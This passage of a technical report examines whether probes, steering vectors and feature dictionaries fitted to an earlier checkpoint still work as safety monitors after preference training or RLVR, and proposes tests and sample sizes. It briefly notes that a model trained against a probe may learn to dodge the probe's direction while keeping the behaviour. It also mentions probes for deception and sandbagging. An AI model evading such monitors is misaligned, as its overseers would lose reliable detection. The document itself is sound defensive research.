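The first row probably exaggerates the effect of SFT, because the pretrained model received plain text and the SFT model received chat-formatted prompts. The other rows don't have this problem. They are some of the most direct evidence that a probe and its threshold can still work after preference training and RLVR, and they agree with the tiny changes Tsatsos saw in the SimpleRL-Zoo models.

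The Tülu 3 DPO stage, where Mukherjee and colleagues found 81.4% of the weights unchanged, is a rare case with both a sparsity figure and a probe result for the same model. The old probe's AUC hardly changed, but the threshold drifted enough that the probe missed about 5 more harmful prompts in every 100. This shows that a sparse update can shift a threshold, though one case can't show whether sparsity kept the AUC stable.

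The RLVR results come from models for which RLVR was the final training stage, after SFT and DPO. They don't cover long runs such as ProRL, or training that rewards behaviour related to the probe's concept.

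## Whether steering vectors and feature dictionaries carry over

Probes trained on earlier checkpoints kept almost all of their AUC through the final training stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Steering vectors and dictionaries might not do as well, because they depend on more of the model staying the same. A probe keeps working if one direction at one layer still separates two classes. A steering vector also requires the later layers to respond to it as before. A dictionary requires thousands of directions to keep their meanings, and the same features to be active on the same text.

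### Reading a direction and acting on it

Nothing after a probe's layer affects its score. A steering vector v, added to an activation h at strength α, is meant to change some later quantity, such as how strongly the model favours refusing over answering. If g(h) is that quantity, then for small α the effect is

g(h + αv) − g(h) ≈ α ∇g(h)·v,

where the gradient ∇g(h) lists how strongly g responds to each coordinate of h. The gradient depends on all the later weights and, because the later layers are nonlinear, on h itself. Training can therefore weaken an old vector by changing the later weights, or by moving the activations to a region where the same weights respond differently.

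For example, suppose the refusal score is the first coordinate minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. At h = (2, 0), adding the vector (1, 0) raises the score from 1 to 2. If training shifts every activation by (−2, 0), the same vector moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the score stays at 0. The later weights haven't changed, and a probe on the first coordinate still ranks every prompt correctly, but the steering vector no longer works on this prompt.

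### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train steering vectors directly. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer. Each vector was the same for every token and prompt, and training rewarded correct maths answers as in ordinary RLVR. On four Qwen and Llama models, accuracy ranged from about 7 points below full training to 8 points above it.

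Part of the gain probably came from better formatting. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K, but an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box. Since a few fixed vectors were enough for this improvement, the model could presumably solve many of the problems before the vectors were added.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, used larger models and six maths benchmarks. The table gives average accuracies.

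| Model | Before training | Steering vectors only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

With random sampling, the vectors recovered 97% of the gain from full training in the Qwen model and 96% in the Llama model. Random sampling lowers the untrained models' scores most. With greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token, the Qwen model scored 24.8% before training, and the vectors recovered 84% of the gain.

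Some of what the vectors learned was very simple. In the Qwen model, a single vector at the last layer gave about half the full gain, mostly by making the answer more likely to begin with "To". Just appending "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of that vector's benefit.

The result also shows that the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of an update's effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 coordinates in its residual stream, so a full set of vectors contains about 100,000 numbers, or 0.001% of the model's parameters. If developers stored the vectors as biases, which a layer adds to its output whatever the input, the update would be about 99.999% sparse. Yet it would move the activations of every token at every layer and improve the model's maths almost as much as full training. This is possible because a bias always has its full effect, while an ordinary weight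 has little effect when the input it multiplies is near zero.

### A constant shift moves scores without rotating anything

Adding a constant vector at a layer shifts every activation there equally, as in the six-point example. The mean difference keeps its direction, but every score from an old probe changes by the same amount, so the probe's threshold may no longer classify activations correctly.

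This holds only at the layer where the vector is added, because later layers turn a constant shift into a different shift for each token. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine between each token's shift and the average shift. In the Qwen model, it was at least 0.8 one layer later, but for vectors added in the first few layers it eventually fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. At a cosine of 0.35, only about 12% of a shift's squared length lies along the shared direction. The rest can rotate the concept direction if it differs systematically between positive and negative examples, so even training that can only add constant vectors doesn't guarantee that concept directions stay fixed in later layers.

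### Constant vectors in image generators

In the language-model experiments, reinforcement learning could change only the vectors. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested whether constant vectors can also reproduce the effects of weight changes already made by ordinary reinforcement learning. They studied diffusion transformers, which generate images or video by gradually removing noise.

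For each of eight public models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers froze the starting model and fitted vectors to make its predictions match the trained model's. The vectors varied by layer and by stage of noise removal, but were the same for every prompt. Adding the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain for the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% for the two video models.

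The study also compared the fitted vectors with a simpler and more obvious measure of what training changed, the average difference between the trained and starting models' activations. Adding this difference to the starting model recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain. The gap was especially large for a model trained to write legible text in images, where the average difference recovered 21.5% of the gain and the fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. The component of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average difference kept 96% of their benefit. The average change in activations was therefore a poor guide to what caused the improvement.

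A constant vector can help with different prompts in different ways because later layers combine it with each prompt's own activations. In one experiment, researchers made the image tokens attend to the unsteered versions of the text tokens, and the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in text rendering and 10.5% of their gain in image preference scores. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning also lost most of their gains under this intervention. Steering in these models therefore depends on attention in later layers, as the gradient formula implies.

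These results support Sinii and colleagues' findings, but they don't show that constant vectors would reproduce most of what reinforcement learning does to a language model. An image generator refines the whole image together, whereas a language model writes one token at a time, and the useful change may depend on the position. In the Llama model, for example, the last-layer vector mainly promoted the word "Step" at the start of the answer. When the model always chose the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps affecting the model after the first word.

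A constant vector that reproduces the reward doesn't reproduce everything training did, because the trained weights move each prompt's activations by a different amount. Meral and colleagues added their vectors to the starting models and did not test whether vectors from before training still work in the trained models.

The method did less well when supervised training taught an image model to draw people it had never seen. Constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain, less than an adapter with the same number of parameters. After reinforcement learning, such an adapter had no detectable advantage in any model where the researchers tried it, and it did worse in one video model. This is good evidence that, in image generators, reinforcement learning mainly draws on abilities the starting model already has.

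### Moving a vector to a later model

Sinii and colleagues also moved sets of trained vectors between related models. The table shows the cases closest to reusing an old tool, where vectors from a pretrained model are used in a later version of that model. The last column divides the gain from the old vectors by the gain from vectors trained on the later model.

| Vectors from | Added to | No vectors | Old vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain |
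|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct version | 13.4% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths version | 11.3% | 19.5% | 34.1% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct version | 35.8% | 37.5% | 38.9% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths version | 14.3% | 23.4% | 42.8% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct version, pretrained model's prompt template | 3.3% | 17.0% | 21.8% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct version, chat template | 11.8% | 11.7% | 26.1% | −0.01 |

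Most of the old vectors helped, but much less reliably than old probes do. The shares in the table range from none to nearly all of the gain, and in one transfer between two later Qwen models the vectors lowered accuracy, with a share of −0.34. Some of the shares are also imprecise. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model gains only 3 points of accuracy from its own vectors, so a share of 0.55 is less than 2 points.

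The two Llama rows use the same old vectors and the same model, and differ only in the prompt template. The vectors gave three quarters of the possible gain with the template they were trained on, and none with the other. Without any vectors, the instruct model did much worse with the first template than with the second, so part of the apparent transfer may have come from helping the model with an unfamiliar format. Either way, a steering vector can stop working even when the weights haven't changed.

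A single operation in a later layer can also greatly change a vector's effect. When the researchers trained one vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, those at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% accuracy, compared with 38% for the one at layer 25. The cause was the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector added just after that step did about as well as the one at layer 25. If normalisation can weaken a vector optimised for its exact position, a change in later layers could plausibly weaken an old vector too.

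The angle between an old and a new steering vector doesn't show whether the old one still works. When the shift caused by the layer-7 vector reached layer 16, its cosine with the vector trained at layer 16 was only 0.14, but the two vectors gave similar accuracies, 37.3% and 40.1%. Direction still matters, because vectors forced to be perpendicular to the original ones at layers 14 and 15 worked less well.

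### Refusal vectors

Whether refusal vectors carry over matters more for safety. A refusal vector is usually the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the pretrained model's vector in later versions and found that post-training changes the refusal direction, so the old vector has "limited forward transferability". Earlier work found that the instruct model's vector does carry over to the pretrained model. This difference may arise because pretrained models seldom refuse. Their vector may mostly represent harm, which is useful for probing, and only weakly affect the decision to refuse.

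The new direction also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models to refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that include written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the pretrained model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were the most alike. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers (angles of 37° to 44°). The training data may explain part of the difference, because the ORPO runs used 11,179 prompts and the SFT runs about 20,000.

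The models also responded differently to steering along their own refusal directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at a strength of 10 cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from around 30% to 4% or less, regardless of training method. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on the same questions varied by only a few points. Strengths are hard to compare across models because their activations differ in size, but a strength that is safe in one model can't be assumed safe in another.

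Adding a vector worked best outside the layers where refusal seemed to happen. Nguyen and colleagues found the layers involved in refusal by activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which layers change the answer. In the Gemma model trained on written reasoning, steering at the layers with the strongest patching effects reduced successful attacks by 5.8 percentage points. Steering at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations reduced them by 18.8 points. Those layers were also earlier in the network, so the vector had more later layers to act through.

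This study excluded reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. ORPO is still relevant to sparsity because Mukherjee and colleagues found 53% and 77% of the weights unchanged in two public ORPO models. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't count the changed weights or try the pretrained model's vectors in the trained models. Their results show that the best direction after training differs from the pretrained model's, but not how well the old direction would work in the trained models.

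### Dictionaries that reconstruct well but fire differently

In early experiments in 2024, replacing Mistral and Qwen chat models' activations with reconstructions from dictionaries trained on the pretrained models made next-token predictions only slightly worse. The reconstructions failed on fewer than 1% of tokens, which had unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. Dictionaries also failed to carry over in a small Gemma model whose weights had changed unusually much between the pretrained and chat versions, which suggests that the size of an update matters for dictionaries too.

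Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, extended this to six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the pretrained models, with 100 features active at a time. Applied to chat models reading conversations, the dictionaries did 7% to 8% worse, measured by unexplained variance. Switching the text from web pages to conversations made them about 5% worse, and switching the model added only 2% to 3%. Changing both at once would therefore make a loss that came mostly from the text look like an effect of training.

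The two models can activate different features even when reconstruction quality is similar. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the cosine between the two models' activations was below 0.9. Of the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. With 100 active features per model, that is about 18 to 67 shared features. Activations moved most on these tokens, so the overlap on other tokens is probably higher.

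The researchers call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features instead of creating new ones. If so, a feature's direction can remain useful while its label becomes wrong, because people label features by the texts that activate them.

Counting changed features can also exaggerate how much the activations changed. Suppose a dictionary keeps only the two strongest features, and three features have strengths of 5.00, 3.02 and 3.00. If the third rises to 3.05, it replaces the second, so only one of the three features is active both before and after, although no strength changed by more than 2%. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a fixed dictionary to measure the effects of SFT, and correctly argues that any change in the dictionary's output reflects a real change in the model. But a small change in the activations can cause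 a large change in which features fire.

*Feature Drift* shows the practical effect of this in a refusal experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers used the pretrained model's dictionary to choose the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, once with the pretrained model's activations and once with the chat model's. Only 5 features appeared in both sets. The researchers then combined the features in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested both combinations in the chat model.

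| | Features chosen on pretrained model | Features chosen on chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing the direction | about 70% | about 10% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding the direction | under 5% | about 50% |

The old dictionary contained features that control refusal in the chat model, but the pretrained model's activity didn't identify them. The features chosen using that activity failed even though the researchers had fitted their combination to the chat model's refusal direction. The chat model received its chat template and the pretrained model didn't, so some of the difference in the chosen features may come from the template.

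Removing the successful combination had almost the same effect as removing the refusal direction, even though the two were about 59° apart. The trained maths vectors also worked despite a large angle.

Dictionaries can fail much worse than this. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the original dictionary reconstructed the activations worse than a vector of zeros would have, and about 80% of the features no longer overlapped. This shows that dictionaries don't always survive fine-tuning, but the training was supervised and the model was a vision model, so we can't infer from it what reinforcement learning does to a language model.

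### Which results isolate reinforcement learning

Many of these comparisons involve other kinds of training, and those that involve only reinforcement learning didn't test whether a steering vector or feature dictionary made before training still works in the trained model.

| Study | Training that separates the models | Old tool tested in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sinii and colleagues, trained vectors | Reinforcement learning of the vectors only | None |
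| Sinii and colleagues, moved vectors | Instruction tuning or maths training | Steering vectors |
| Meral and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, in image and video models | None |
| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | SFT or full post-training | Refusal vector |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SFT or ORPO | None |
| Galichin and colleagues | Chat training, typically SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback | Dictionary |

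Du and colleagues steered with features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, but their experiments don't fill this gap either. They steered the starting model, and the training data for their dictionary included activations from the trained versions.

In the SimpleRL-Zoo models, activations moved by less than 2% of their size, so an old steering vector would be added to almost the same activations, and an old feature dictionary would receive almost the same inputs. This indirectly suggests that serious failure is less likely for both tools when a model has barely changed. But those activations were measured at the layers the probes used, and a steering vector's effect also depends on how every later layer responds to the steered activation, which ordinary prompts may never produce.

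## What evidence would justify reusing a tool from the earlier model

Anyone who has both versions of a model can test an old tool directly instead of inferring from the weights whether it should still work. The table lists six tests, ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. Tests 1 and 2 can reveal problems, but only tests 3 to 6 measure how well the tool works.

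| Test | What it needs | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the weights | Both sets of weights | The update is small | Whether activations moved |
| 2. Run the same prompts through both models | Prompts, mostly unlabelled | Old scores barely moved on those prompts | Other kinds of prompt |
| 3. Score the old probe beside a refitted one | Labelled prompts | The old probe still ranks examples well | Whether the threshold holds |
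| 4. Recheck the threshold | Many harmless prompts and some harmful ones | Error rates are still acceptable | Text that the model writes |
| 5. Repeat on the trained model's own answers | Newly labelled answers | The probe works on the new model's text | Steering |
| 6. Steer at several strengths | Many generated answers | The old vector still has its effect | Effects on other behaviour |

### Comparing the weights

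The comparison has to start from the checkpoint that reinforcement learning started from. Zhu and colleagues list Klear-Reasoner-8B, whose developers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT and then GRPO. The SFT stage left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and the GRPO stage left 69.5% unchanged. Anyone who compared the final model with Qwen3-8B-Base would wrongly attribute changes that came mostly from SFT to reinforcement learning. The test record should therefore name the exact checkpoints, number format and prompt template.

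Sparsity, measured with the bf16-aware count, is more informative when reported with two measures of the update's size. These are its Frobenius norm as a share of the weights' Frobenius norm, and its spectral norm, which is the greatest length the update can give a vector of length 1. Suppose 15% of the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix each change by 0.00012. The update's Frobenius norm is 0.19 wherever the changes fall. Its spectral norm is about 0.006 if their positions and signs are random, but 0.19, about 32 times as large, if they fill a single block of rows and columns and all have the same sign.

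A third number, ‖Dᵀw‖, is specific to the probe. Here D is the change to a matrix that writes to the residual stream before the probe's layer, and w is the vector of the probe's weights. For an input x to that matrix, D can directly change the probe's score by at most ‖Dᵀw‖‖x‖. This bound leaves out changes to x that come from earlier layers, so a low value is some evidence of a stable score but doesn't guarantee one.

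### Measuring how far scores move

For test 2, the old probe scores the same prompt in the starting model (s) and the trained model (s′). The change, s′ − s, is expressed as a fraction of the distance between the two classes' average scores in the starting model.

Suppose a probe gives harmless prompts an average score of 0 on the earlier model and harmful prompts an average of 10. If both averages rise by 1 on the later model, each has shifted by 10% of the original gap. The probe still ranks harmful prompts higher on average, but the old threshold may misclassify some prompts. If only the harmful average changes, falling by 3, the gap shrinks by 30%. The variation in how individual scores change also matters, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave both averages the same.

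Differences between software set-ups can cause some apparent movement, and running the starting model through both set-ups shows how much. If identical weights give scores that differ by 2% of the separation, a 2% shift after training is not evidence that the model changed. The prompts should also cover the tool's intended use, because activations can move more on unrelated prompts than on the training task.

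### Comparing the old probe with a refitted one

A probe has to work on the starting model before anyone can test whether it still works after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the researchers first fitted probes to an unmodified model and checked that they generalised to held-out data. They then applied the probes, without refitting them, to each fine-tuned model, both with a plain prompt and with each of three system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation).

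If the old probe does worse on the trained model but a refitted one does well, the old probe is out of date. If both do worse, the property has become harder to read linearly, or the labels no longer fit. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports both accuracies for a probe that identifies which task a prompt has assigned to a given name. During reinforcement learning on code with GRPO, the old probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

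This result is direct evidence that RLVR can make a probe stale, although probes stayed stable in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. The decline in the refitted probe is less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports no detectable trend in refitted probes during what appears to be the same run.

Test 3 also needs a classifier that uses only the text, because the old probe may be detecting little more than alarming words. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, and a newly fitted probe for harm still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". If a word-count classifier does as well as the old probe, the classifier is the safer tool because changes to the model can't affect it.

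If the training reward included the old probe's scores, those scores are poor evidence of whether the model still shows the behaviour. They might fall because the model has learned to avoid the probe's direction, even though the behaviour remains. In that case, a refitted probe and human labels are essential.

### Rechecking the threshold

Checking that a threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts takes a lot of data. If it flags 2 of 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. For 10 of 1,000, the interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and for 100 of 10,000, about 0.8% to 1.2%. Harmless prompts are usually plentiful, so collecting enough of them is practical. Measuring the detection rate also requires harmful prompts.

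A threshold can fail on new data even when the model hasn't changed. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied them to OR-Bench with the same starting models, where they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts. Testing a threshold on new data therefore requires running both the earlier model and the trained one, because a failure caused by the data could otherwise look like an effect of training.

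### Repeating the test on the model's own answers

Tests 2 to 4 give both models the same text, but a probe that monitors answers will be used on different text after training, because the trained model writes different answers. In 12 comparisons by Duan, fine-tuning lowered the AUC of probes on responses by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. None of those updates used reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning also changes a model's answers, which is a reason to test probes on responses separately.

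Running both models on both sets of answers helps identify why the old probe fails. If it fails on the new answers even in the starting model, the new text is the cause. If it fails only in the trained model, the activations have changed.

The risk probably depends on the property. Paper Notes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarises a study that compared probes trained on a model's own text with probes trained on text from elsewhere. Probes for behaviour evident in the text were robust, but those for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) were much more sensitive to a change of domain. The study recommends testing on answers that the model wrote itself when it had an incentive to misbehave. This test takes more work than the earlier ones because someone has to label those answers afresh.

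### Steering at several strengths

For a steering vector, the useful measurement is a dose-response curve, which plots the behaviour against the vector's strength. Four curves are enough for a basic test:

- the old vector in the starting model
- the old vector in the trained model
- a new vector, fitted in the same way, in the trained model
- random vectors of the same length in the trained model

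If the old vector works as well as before at twice its former strength, adjusting the strength may be enough. If its effect levels off far below the new vector's as strength increases, it needs replacing. If it does no better than the random vectors, its effect does not depend on its direction.

Experiments on Pythia, a family of open models with public pretraining checkpoints, show why random vectors are necessary for comparison. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that early in pretraining, steering the 1.4-billion-parameter model with vectors based on a probe corrected 3 of 324 wrong answers, while random vectors corrected 5. At the end of pretraining, the probe-based vectors corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, and random vectors corrected 21.

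Counting only corrected answers can also hide harm. At an intermediate checkpoint, steering with the probe-based vectors corrected 56 of 298 wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8% because steering also made some right answers wrong.

To test a feature dictionary, a developer can compare its reconstruction error on the same text in both models, then check that the important features still activate on texts that fit their labels.

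### Making sure the test can detect failure

Passing a test is weak evidence for reusing a tool if any tool would have passed. The reinforcement learning must therefore have changed the model measurably, which is why Tsatsos excluded the SimpleRL-Zoo models. The OLMo-3 checkpoints from the code run are better test cases because they are public and a frozen probe lost accuracy on them.

The test also needs a positive control, a model on which the tool is known to fail. Making one can take little training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, using low-rank adapters. The AUC of ordinary probes for unsafe prompts fell by 0.08 to 0.10 in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.05 to 0.08 in the larger one.

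A heavily trained model isn't necessarily a positive control. The old probes still worked on the distilled models that Tsatsos tested, even though those models had rotated by over 30°. A control can also be too easy, because a test that detects a complete failure could still miss a drop of 0.05. In the study of relative representations, for example, probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance level.

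Control models damaged to different degrees are more useful for testing probes, and varying the KL penalty during SFT could produce them. Elcock and colleagues found that 32 of 112 behavioural measures shifted after SFT, and 13 shifted after SFT with a strong KL penalty.

### Setting a margin in advance

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are inconsistent with no change. A small study often finds no significant change even when the tool's performance has dropped seriously. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is smaller than a chosen margin.

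Elcock and colleagues test for equivalence with two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test must rule out a rise of 5 points or more, and the other must rule out a fall of 5 points or more. If either fails, the result does not count as equivalent, even when the measured change is near zero. For a probe's AUC, only a loss matters, so the test for a fall is enough.

The margin should reflect how much harm a loss in AUC would do. Before the main run, Duan defined a serious drop as a loss of at least 0.05 AUC. That is too large for a monitor with few false alarms, because a much smaller loss can greatly reduce detection. A margin of 0.02 is more suitable, but it requires more data.

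### How much data a margin of 0.02 needs

With n examples in each class and an AUC of A, a widely used approximation for the standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n².

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the chance that two random positives both score above the same negative. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the chance that one positive scores above two random negatives. For A = 0.90 and n = 200, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, which gives a standard error of 0.016.

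If a developer measures the two models' AUCs on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single AUC, or 0.023. Even if the two measured AUCs are identical, a one-sided 5% test can't exclude a loss of 0.037.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the estimated change in AUC more precise, because a prompt that is hard to classify in one model is usually hard to classify in the other. If each AUC estimate has standard error SE and the two estimates have correlation r, the standard error of their difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). The table gives the largest loss in AUC that the data can't rule out when the measured change is zero and the AUC is 0.90.

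| Examples per class | Standard error of one AUC | Separate prompts | Same prompts, r = 0.8 | Same prompts, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

These correlations are realistic. The intervals that Tsatsos reports for OR-Bench imply correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.94, if the AUCs on both models are about equally uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the interval for the AUC runs from 0.642 to 0.694, while the interval for the change after distillation is about half as wide, from +0.027 to +0.056.

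Even with paired prompts, 200 examples per class is barely enough. At a correlation of 0.8, a probe whose performance had not dropped would pass a 0.02 margin only about 63% of the time, because chance often produces a small measured loss. With 400 examples per class, it would pass about 88% of the time.

These figures account for uncertainty from the prompts, but not from training. When Duan repeated one kind of fine-tuning with three random seeds, the median change in AUC differed by up to 0.024 between runs. A tool that passes on one checkpoint therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

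### An invented case, from 85% sparsity to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a probe to flag harmful requests to its chat model. The probe has an AUC of 0.95 and, at the chosen threshold, flags 1% of harmless requests and 50% of harmful ones. The company then trains the model with RLVR on maths. After confirming that it has the right two checkpoints, it finds that 85% of the bf16 weights are unchanged and that the update's norm is 0.3% of the weights' norm.

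Neither figure settles whether the probe still works, so the company runs 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests through both models. It sets its rules in advance:

- If the data can't exclude an AUC loss of 0.02, refit the probe.
- If they can, but the old threshold flags fewer than 0.5% or more than 1.5% of harmless requests, or under 45% of harmful ones, set a new threshold.
- Otherwise, reuse the probe as it is.

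The table shows three possible results, calculated for scores that follow bell curves of equal width. The sparsity is 85% in all of them.

| | Before training | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of harmless scores, share of class separation | | +0.9% | −21% | +4% |
| Shift of harmful scores, share of class separation | | +0.4% | −21% | −30% |
| AUC of old probe | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.860 |
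| AUC of refitted probe | | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Harmless requests flagged at old threshold | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Harmful requests flagged at old threshold | 50% | 50% | 31% | 24% |
| Harmful requests flagged at a new 1% threshold | | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| Decision | | Reuse | New threshold | Refit |

In result A, if the paired AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the data rule out an AUC loss of more than about 0.006, so the company can keep both the probe and its threshold. In result B, the probe still ranks requests as well as before but misses many more harmful ones. The company can fix this by using harmless requests to set a new threshold.

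In result C, refitting the probe helps but changing the threshold doesn't. The refitted probe's score shows that the distinction is still linearly present. The share of harmless requests flagged has hardly changed, so someone who watched only for false alarms would miss the failure. If the refitted probe had also scored 0.86, the company would need to try another layer or another kind of monitor.

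Result A covers single requests. In a long conversation, the probe's input includes the trained model's earlier answers, so the company would have to run test 5 before using the probe there.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

The company may not need new labels for result C. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan then applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all 111. For harmful prompts, the AUC returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on pairing each prompt's new activation with its old one.

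A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC, which is a lenient standard, and the updates came from low-rank fine-tuning. The repaired probe's threshold also needs to be rechecked.

Refitting may be feasible even if positive examples are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, although adding too many made the probes worse.

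### An experiment to test the inference itself

The six tests show whether one tool works on one model. Testing whether sparsity helps tools keep working in general requires changing sparsity and update size independently. Researchers can do much of this without new training by editing the update from a finished run whose float32 weights are available.

| What varies | What stays fixed | How to do it |
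|---|---|---|
| Share of weights changed | Norm of the update | Keep a random 10%, 30% or 100% of the changes in each matrix and rescale them to the original norm |
| Norm of the update | Which weights change | Multiply the whole update by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 |
| Positions of the changes | Their number and norm | Shuffle the changes within each matrix |

A researcher who keeps 10% of the changes, for example, would multiply each remaining change by about 3.2. All the edited models should stay in float32, because rounding to bf16 would alter the sparsity again. For each model, the researcher would measure the old probe's separation as a fraction of a refitted probe's, then repeat the threshold and steering tests.

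If sparsity itself protects probes, probes fitted before training should work better when fewer weights change, even if the update's norm stays the same. But in a single matrix, random changes move activations roughly in proportion to the update's norm. At a fixed norm, the number of changed weights should therefore make little difference, unless a few inputs are very large. Multiplying the update by a constant should matter much more.

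The shuffled version tests whether the changes are aligned with the inputs. If the real update changes the scores much more than the shuffled one does, neither sparsity nor the norm is enough to predict how an update will affect a probe.

Edited updates may produce models that training never would, so the experiment also needs models trained in different ways. Researchers can control an update's sparsity by choosing which weights to train, and its size by changing the learning rate or the KL penalty. They would still have to measure the final size of each update, since runs that train fewer weights may use a higher learning rate. They should also compare models that improved equally on the training task. Otherwise, a probe might keep working only because the model had learned less.

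The choice of weights matters as well as their number. Zhu and colleagues found that training the half of the weights that contribute most to the principal directions gave much slower progress than training the other half. The study should therefore test several random choices of weights at each level of sparsity. It should also include several starting models, an SFT control, and concepts both related and unrelated to the reward.

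### When the weights might be enough

Comparing the two models' weights is enough to justify reusing a probe in one case, when no weight that feeds into its layer has changed, including the embeddings. This happens when developers train only the later layers. The activations at the probe's layer are then identical for the same text and software, so the probe and its threshold work on any fixed text as they did before, although the trained model may write different text. A steering vector may still have a different effect, because it acts through later layers that may have changed.

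In every other case, developers can use weight evidence at most to choose which tools to test first. A developer who has tested many similar runs could learn what size of update usually breaks a given probe, then start with the probes most at risk. They would need to recheck that estimate whenever the reward, learning rate or starting model changed.

Duan's predictor ranked probes by risk using information available before an update, such as the probe's layer, its original AUC and the type of update. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by this ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the serious drops than simpler methods did. On a new model, the predictor was little better than simple averages, and Duan recommends it for "triage, not certification".

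Even updates that seem harmless can need a spot check. Duan found that quantisation rarely damaged probes, but in the study of relative representations it lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 2 to 4 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by almost nothing in the 7-billion one. If a monitor's failure could go unnoticed, it makes sense to run tests 3 and 4 after every update. The developer usually already has labelled prompts from building the probe, so most of the work is running them through the new model.
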